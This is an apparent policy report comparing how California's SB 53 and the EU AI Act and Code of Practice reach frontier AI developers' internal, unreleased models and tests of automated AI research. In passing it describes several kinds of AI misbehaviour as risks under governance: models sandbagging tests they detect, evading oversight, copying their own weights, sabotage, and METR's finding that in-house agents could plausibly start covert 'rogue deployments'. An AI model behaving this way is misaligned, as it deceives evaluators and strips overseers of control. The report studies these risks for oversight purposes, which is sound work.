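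If an in-house model only writes code or runs experiments for a product with its own pre-training run, it is a separate model from the one in the product. The Act then covers it only if the company has placed the in-house model itself on the market. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it internally, if that use is "essential for providing a product or service" to others.

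Pistillo reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. A bare model is of little use to staff, so the company builds it into an AI system, such as a coding agent with access to files and computing power. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model inside such a system counts as being on the market, so the duties for models apply. The law firm Bird & Bird calls this part of the recital a "hidden but significant legal fiction" in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

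Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered in-house systems but not in-house general-purpose models, it would apply to the less capable models that companies use internally and leave out the most capable ones.

The opposing argument starts from Article 2(1), which sets the scope of the Act. It covers AI systems that a company places on the market *or* puts into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market, although legislators could have added "putting into service" there too. The rule that treats some models as if they had been placed on the market appears only in a recital, alongside an exemption for purely internal processes. The Act also defines systemic risk as something that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which fits a model that other companies build on better than one that never leaves its developer.

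Much then depends on the word "essential", which neither the Act nor the guidelines define. A company could argue that providing a service means running it. On that view, an in-house model that screens every customer's request for misuse would be essential, but one that helps design next year's product would not, because engineers could do the same work more slowly. A regulator could answer that a company cannot provide a product without first building it. That argument gets stronger as companies rely more on their models to build products. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of its research and development in August 2026 would make it harder to call such help incidental.

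Coverage also depends on location, because the definitions refer to use "in the Union" and supply "on the Union market". Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret either phrase. A US company that gave its Paris staff access to an in-house agent would be using it in the EU. If only staff in California had access, the argument for coverage would be weaker. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it, and Pistillo gives the example of research results that a company shares with its European staff. But that clause covers AI systems, not models, and it is uncertain whether a product counts as the "output" of an agent that wrote some of the product's code.

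Even if the in-house model falls outside the Act, some of the computation it uses can count toward the product's total. The Commission includes computation used to generate private training data, even if the company later discards the data. It excludes computation used to train the in-house model itself, or to run experiments from which the company's researchers only learned a better method.

Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train an in-house model and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data with it. The company then uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's total, including the data generation, is 7 × 10^24. This is below the European threshold, even though the model that generated its training data is at 30 times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model if its capabilities were high enough,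 but the company would not have to notify the Commission because of the model's computing power.

The product's documentation might also reveal the in-house model, because Annex XI requires a description of the training process and data. The AI Office could then ask about the in-house model's role, though the documentation would not have to include tests of that model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". This is sound advice for a company's lawyers, but it is not a claim that the Act applies.

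### A model never sold and used only for research

The Act's clearest exclusion, Article 2(6), covers a model or system that a company has "specifically developed" and put to use only for scientific research and development. One example would be a model that researchers train with a hidden flaw to test whether safety training removes it. The company built the model for the experiment and uses it for nothing else, so the exclusion applies even if the company sells other models.

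Most frontier models do not fit that description, because companies train them to do many things. A company that trained a general-purpose model and later reserved it for its research teams would struggle to show that it developed the model "specifically" for science.

What counts as scientific research at an AI company is also disputed. Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the company puts the resulting system into service or on the market. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt small, contained studies of how models work internally, but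 not a model that staff use to improve training methods or get more out of their chips.

A broader reading would exempt much more. Pistillo acknowledges that some scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and that EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. On this reading, an in-house model that did nothing but AI research could be exempt even if its discoveries went into later products. The comparison with chemicals shows that EU law can treat research differently according to its purpose, but AI has no obvious equivalent of the one-tonne limit. Purpose alone is also a poor guide, because a company may not know in advance whether a new learning method will end up in a product.

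If Article 2(6) does not apply, the company could still rely on Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research "before they are placed on the market". It could argue that a model it never sells is always at that stage, so the exclusion is permanent. But "before" might imply that a sale will follow, which would limit the exclusion to a temporary phase in a product's development. Even then, the AI Office would have to show that the company had in some sense placed the model on the market, which would be difficult if only researchers use the model and it is not essential to any product.

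Whether the EU AI Act covers an unreleased model is least certain when the model automates AI research, the internal use that most concerns people worried about runaway progress. SB 53 avoids this problem because its internal-use summary does not distinguish between scientific and commercial research.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act when it took effect on 27 July 2026. It left Recital 97 and all the main provisions on this question unchanged, including the exclusions in Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63), the duties in Articles 51 to 55, and Annex XI. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, companies and other interested parties have asked for more detailed guidance on the research exemptions.

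The Omnibus changed who supervises in-house systems. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, including when that company is also the user. So if the Act covers an in-house coding agent, the AI Office, not a national authority, supervises it. This change has limited effect because most of the Act's duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment, and those duties do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest. Such an agent would not normally be high-risk, so any substantial duties would have to come from the rules for models.

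The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity throughout the EU by approving it through a formal legal act. Signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models therefore remains voluntary for developers.

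## What does the Code of Practice add to the file?

The AI Act lets a company keep most of its evidence about a model until the AI Office asks for it, but a company that signs the Code of Practice promises to send much of that evidence unprompted. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what signatories must send. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

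The chapter requires two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the company manages systemic risk across its models. The Safety and Security Model Report presents the evidence on a particular model and the company's reasons for thinking it safe enough to release.

### Who has signed

The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, following the Code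 does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. It does not have to write a Model Report, but it must show in some other way that it meets those duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office's first requests for information show that it expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". If he is right, the AI Office is using the Code as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, although the Code cannot legally bind them.

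In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the list, which included most of the best-known Western developers. The others were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk.

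xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all. According to Euronews (2025), the company objected that the Code would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta did later sign a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission, but that code does not cover systemic risk.

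The list was slightly longer in August 2025, when about 26 companies had signed. Accexible, one of the smaller signatories, was still on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but was no longer there by September. Meta, xAI and the largest signatories had not changed their positions.

### The Framework

A signatory's Framework must take into account the models the company is developing or using, as well as those it sells. Much of the Framework concerns risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the company defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier.

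OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's Framework, has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model at the second tier might automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model at the third might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

The Code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. OpenAI's public summary falls short of this because it gives no tiers for manipulation, though the confidential version may define them. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

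A signatory must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. A regulator could use the forecast to prepare for a dangerous capability before it arrives. The forecasts are evidently difficult to make. Companies discussed them with the Commission at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

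The Framework must also identify who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. Under the Code, a company can, for example, assign risk monitoring to an executive who has no responsibility for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a detailed checklist for dividing these roles.

A company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets or will meet the training threshold, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework. Since a company may have to notify the Commission before training starts, the AI Office could read the Framework months before there is a finished model to test.

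At least once a year after release, the company must review whether its Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The review must record any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them. The Code expressly requires the company to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, but not the review. If a safety team skipped a test that the company had committed to in the Framework, the company should record this in the review, but the AI Office might not find out unless it asked.

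### Testing before release

During development, a signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen and justified in its Framework. A trigger might be a certain amount of training computation, the end of a training stage, or the moment when more people or tools gain access to the model. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's full standards. If the results are worrying, the signatory must test more thoroughly or begin a full risk assessment.

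The AI Office can see the trigger points in the Framework and question them if they seem too far apart, but it does not automatically receive the results.

A full assessment is compulsory at least once before the company places the model on the market. Samwald and colleagues divide it into four steps:

1. The company identifies the risks. These always include the four named above, and the company must look for others, taking into account capabilities such as automating AI research.
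2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities or the safeguards fail.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

The Code sets standards for the tests themselves. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and tools of a realistic attacker. They must also minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. They should have enough time and suitable access, including, where appropriate, to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

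Many of these standards depend on what is "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond existing best practice. This lets the standards rise as methods improve, but it also means that whether a particular test was good enough can be disputed. The company makes that judgement first, and the AI Office can disagree only once it knows how the company ran the test.

### What the Model Report contains

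The Model Report first describes the model, including its architecture and abilities, how the company trained it, and how it differs from the company's other released models. The company also explains the principles it wants the model to follow and provides the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Smaller companies may give less detail, and a company can cover several models in one report if it cannot explain them separately.

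The company must then justify in detail its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If a company argues that its model cannot carry out a major cyberattack because the model loses track of long tasks, it should state that the argument would no longer hold if new software let the model work reliably for days. Officials would then know which developments to watch for. The company must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

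The evidence for this justification must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, not only the reassuring ones. The company must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with human scores. It must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities.

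For each relevant evaluation, the company has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These might show whether a model failed because the task was beyond it or because the testing software crashed, which a score alone cannot show.

Five samples are enough to expose a common problem but not a rare one. If a software fault spoiled one attempt in ten, five random samples would have only about a 41% chance of including a spoiled one. The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must then provide a sufficiently large number. The company also draws the samples itself, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random.

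The Model Report also covers the company's safeguards and their limitations. For security, the company names the kinds of attackers it aims to keep out and explains how its protections do so. If it uses alternatives to the security measures the Code lists, it must show that they achieve the same purpose.

Finally, the company describes at a high level how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its more advanced models may differ. It should also tell the AI Office about developments that change the wider risks, such as a much more efficient way to train models or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

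### When the report arrives and when it changes

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the company approving it |
| Model Report | By the time the company places the model on the market |
| Model Report, if delayed | An interim report without delay, and the full report up to 15 business days late |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of the company approving the update |
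| Detailed records of tests and safeguards | On request |

The AI Office does not have to approve a Model Report before the company releases the model. A company can send the report on launch day, which leaves officials no time to study it before the public starts using the model.

A company can delay the full Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risks. It need not include the full test results, so the AI Office would have the company's argument before it had all the evidence. The company may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

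A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for release. This could happen because:

- further training or new tools have made the model more capable;
- people are using the model in a materially different way;
- the model, or a similar one, has caused a serious incident or nearly done so;
- better tests suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

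If the company itself causes the change, for example by giving a released model a powerful new tool, it must finish a new full assessment and update the report before it offers the changed version. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time to do this, which the Code does not define.

A company must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

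### Outside evaluators

Before release, both the company's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model. Outside testing is not required for "similarly safe or safer" models, or when a company searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to find one. A company that finds no evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

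To use the first exception, the company compares the new model with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known features that make it materially more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could often meet these conditions, but a new flagship model usually could not.

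The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. But a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore avoid outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an older model that no outsider has tested.

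Evaluators must have relevant expertise and must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. A small testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the independence requirement. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts were broadly positive but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission describes the resulting report, published in October, as the AI Office's current view, which may change.

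The company must give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. It describes these arrangements in the Model Report or has the evaluators describe them to the AI Office directly. The second option would let evaluators tell officials that they had too little time or could not test the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must also attach any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain which exception applied.

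Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it can delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

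### Records and publication

A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and of how the model fits into larger AI systems, for at least ten years after placing it on the market. It must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. It must also keep track of the main decisions in its risk assessment so it can show the AI Office how it followed the Code.

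The public sees much less. A company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. A Model Report summary must still describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. A company does not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

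A company can publish one document as both its public summary under the Code and its frontier AI framework under SB 53, as OpenAI does with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### What the AI Office learns about internal use

The Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) defines "use" to include a signatory's use of its own model. A signatory promises to continue developing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. In the Model Report, the signatory must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models. It must also describe the versions in use, which could include one that only its staff can access.

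The Code's security rules apply to unreleased models too. A company must keep a register of every place where it stores a model's weights, restrict who can reach them, and check the backgrounds of staff who might gain access. It must also guard against the model copying its own weights elsewhere, for example by running it in an isolated environment.

The Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market. If staff use a model for six months before launch, the company should run its lighter tests during that time, and the AI Office should already have the Framework, but officials would normally see the test results only at launch. If the company never releases the model, as Anthropic intended with Model 2, the report is never due. The ten-year period for keeping records also runs from release, so it does not clearly apply to such a model.

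The AI Office might still learn something about an unreleased model from the report on a released one, because a company must mention other AI models that it intends to use in further development. That description can be high-level and would not have to include tests of the unreleased model.

OpenAI appears to read its duties on internal use narrowly. According to its public summary, it applies its risk processes to models it has released and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. That description would not seem to cover an employee using an in-house model to plan a cyberattack. The Code's commitment on internal use has no such limit, and neither does SB 53's requirement that a framework cover catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI could reply that the Code only explains how to comply with the AI Act and cannot extend it to models the Act does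 not cover.

California's internal-use summary contains much less than a Model Report but can arrive sooner. Three months after staff start using a new model, Cal OES might receive a page stating that the company considers the risk low, with no test results. The AI Office might wait another three months, until the model's release, but it would then receive the test results, samples of the model's output and the company's full reasoning.

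## Do the duties cover tests of a model's ability to do AI research?

The duties cover these tests only indirectly. SB 53 does not mention AI research, so a test of that ability matters under the law only if the developer treats the ability as a route to one of the harms on California's list. The EU's Code of Practice names automated AI research as a possible source of risk, but the risk that companies must assess is loss of control. Much of what a regulator learns, and when, therefore depends on the developer's own threshold for AI research ability.

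### SB 53's three kinds of incident

SB 53's three kinds of catastrophic incident are assistance with weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without supervision, and a model's evasion of control. AI research is not among them. If in-house models doubled the pace of a company's research, the change would build up over months and would not by itself kill anyone or damage property.

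It could still lead to harms on the list. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The think tank IFP examined their argument and described three ways that automated research might cause serious harm:

- It could produce models with dangerous biological or cyber abilities before anyone has prepared defences.
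- It could outpace the company's methods for monitoring and controlling its models.
- It could put a company's in-house models so far ahead of public ones that the company gains great economic power, or an advantage in areas such as cyber operations.

IFP considers these risks plausible but hard to evaluate with the existing evidence. The first two could lead to incidents of the kinds SB 53 lists. The third doesn't fit any of those kinds, because a company could gain that power without any single incident.

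The model that does the research may not be the model that later causes the harm. SB 53 seems to allow for this, because it covers a developer's use of "a frontier model" that materially contributes to an incident "involving a frontier model" and does not require the two to be the same. If a company used an in-house agent to design a successor that escaped and caused a disaster, that use could count. But the risk must also be foreseeable and material, and a company could argue that it cannot foresee what a model two generations away will do.

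In practice, whether the duties cover these tests depends mostly on the developer's frontier AI framework. The developer chooses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and describes them in the framework under item (a)(2). If the framework includes a threshold for AI research capability as a route to losing control, the company assesses the risk when a model crosses it and includes the assessment in its next internal-use summary. If the framework has thresholds only for weapons and cyberattacks, the company could run the same tests, get the same results and have nothing to report. It would still have to explain how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight, but it could do that with tests for sabotage, without measuring research ability.

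Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, for SB 53. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. A later description by Anthropic adds harmful manipulation. Neither description lists AI research as a category.

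Anthropic's threshold for AI research is in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to a footnote, the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition separately. A model could therefore cross the threshold without automatically triggering any duty under SB 53. Anthropic's legal assessments might still cover research ability when they consider sabotage, since a model that does much of the company's research has more chances to tamper with it.

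In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law with four categories of catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The fourth is AI that automates its own research and development. Loss of control is a separate category, so Anthropic evidently does not think it covers the whole problem of automated AI research. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also list recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to respond to, and some bills would name it.

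### A source of risk in the Code of Practice

An appendix to the Code by Samwald and colleagues lists 14 model capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk. One is the ability "to automate AI research and development", and another is a model's ability to copy or improve itself. A source is a factor that might give rise to a risk, alone or together with others. Companies must consider these sources when they identify risks, but they don't have to treat each one as a risk.

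The Code requires signatories to assess one risk related to AI research, loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among its possible causes. Signatories must also set measurable tiers for this risk, but none of the tiers has to concern AI research. A company could base them all on how well a model evades oversight.

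The Code is stricter about results, since the Model Report must include every relevant one. A company that has tested its model's ability to do AI research would struggle to call the results irrelevant, because the Code links that ability to loss of control.

| How automated research might cause harm | Matching category in SB 53 | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities arrive before defences | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack | Two of the four compulsory risks |
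| The company loses control of its models | Evasion of control | A compulsory risk |
| The company gains excessive power | None | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

A signatory could also identify runaway research as a separate systemic risk. Runaway research has two features that the Code says such risks often share: harm that develops faster than safeguards and harm that sets off other harms. But runaway research inside one company might not meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant effect on the EU market.

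### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet its AI research threshold. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. This requires several things:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
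- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, with the combined effect of a ninefold increase in scale. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

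The second route concerns the company's overall rate of progress, so no test of a single model can determine whether Anthropic has met it. It therefore fits poorly in documents that cover one model at a time, such as SB 53's transparency report and the EU Model Report. It fits better in the internal-use summary, which can cover all of a company's in-house models together.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop using a model internally. The company plans instead to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and externally reviewed public reports on all of this. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with any developer at this threshold making a strong argument that even malicious employees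 with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

In the stricter first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has also revised the AI research threshold several times. It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025 and clarified what "doubling" meant in April 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

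OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For AI self-improvement, a model is High if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent better than human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

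According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's policy also calls for protection against unpredictable or deceptive behaviour when its staff use a High-rated model heavily for research. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, and some experts questioned whether the company had put this protection in place properly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote the framework.

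Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the first if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers. Google DeepMind said it would review the case for safety before releasing a model that reached either threshold, and before any large-scale internal use. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, but had no threshold for AI research.

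### What developers have published and what reviewers found

Anthropic has published much more than the law requires about internal use. Its policy commits it to a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover in-house models that pose significantly greater research or sabotage risks than those in earlier reports, including any that do large-scale research fully autonomously. If Anthropic finds that it has such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

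The first report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument using non-public material from the company. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it added an updated version and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

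The second report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed that for 11 months it had not run its biological weapons filters on contractors' conversations with its models. Besides Model 2, the 186-page report described Model 1, a less capable in-house successor to Claude Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

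Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use. A regulator could question each claim separately, but could not do this with a one-page summary that only called the risk low.

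*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but "with noticeably less conviction". According to a news report carried by the brokerage site Webull, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. It also said that AI had made research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet think it had doubled the speed. The company was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

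METR reviewed two sections of the August report on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR also had extensive non-public data for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and thought the public version understated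 the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of 2.

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main result, which is that capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which is too wide to show whether the company had passed a threshold of 2.

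Informed readers therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that it already had. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by 15 July. IFP notes that independent benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. Such benchmarks can lag behind the research, which a company does months before anyone can test the resulting model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found from their tests of public models that measurement is also becoming harder.

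Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which depended on redacted material. A confidential filing to a regulator would avoid helping competitors, but neither law clearly requires a company to file this evidence while a model remains in-house.

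Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

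Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, is dated one day earlier. It says that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the card assesses a single model rather than the company's expected progress. But SB 53 lets developers use a system card as their transparency report, so someone who relied on the card alone would have missed the more important finding. Anthropic may also have reported that finding to Cal OES in a confidential summary, but the public has no way to find out.

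For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR also tested the most capable in-house models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and examined non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, which is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run autonomously without people knowing. Such a deployment is close to SB 53's third kind of incident, but it need not cause harm on the scale the law requires.

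### An example: in-house from January, released in June

Suppose a large Californian company has signed the Code and plans to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, enough for both laws to apply. Training ends in January 2027, and staff start using the model immediately. In February, the company decides that the model has crossed the company's AI research threshold. It releases the model in California and the EU on 15 June. The company sends its internal-use summaries to Cal OES at the end of each quarter.

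| Date | Cal OES receives | AI Office receives | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026: company allocates computing power for training | Nothing | Notice by 15 October, with the estimated number of operations | Two-week limit in the AI Act |
| 12 November: last day to approve the Framework | Nothing | Framework by 19 November, if it does not already have it | Time limits in the Code |
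| 15 January 2027: training ends and staff start using the model | Nothing | Nothing | The company |
| 10 February: model crosses the AI research threshold | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company changes its Framework | The company |
| 31 March: quarterly filing | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment from internal use | Nothing | The company's reporting schedule |
| 15 June: release | No filing, but the company publishes a transparency report | Model Report, or an interim report | The company |
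| 30 June: quarterly filing | Summary of any further assessments | Nothing | The company's reporting schedule |
| 6 July: last day for a delayed report | Nothing | Full Model Report | 15-business-day limit in the Code |

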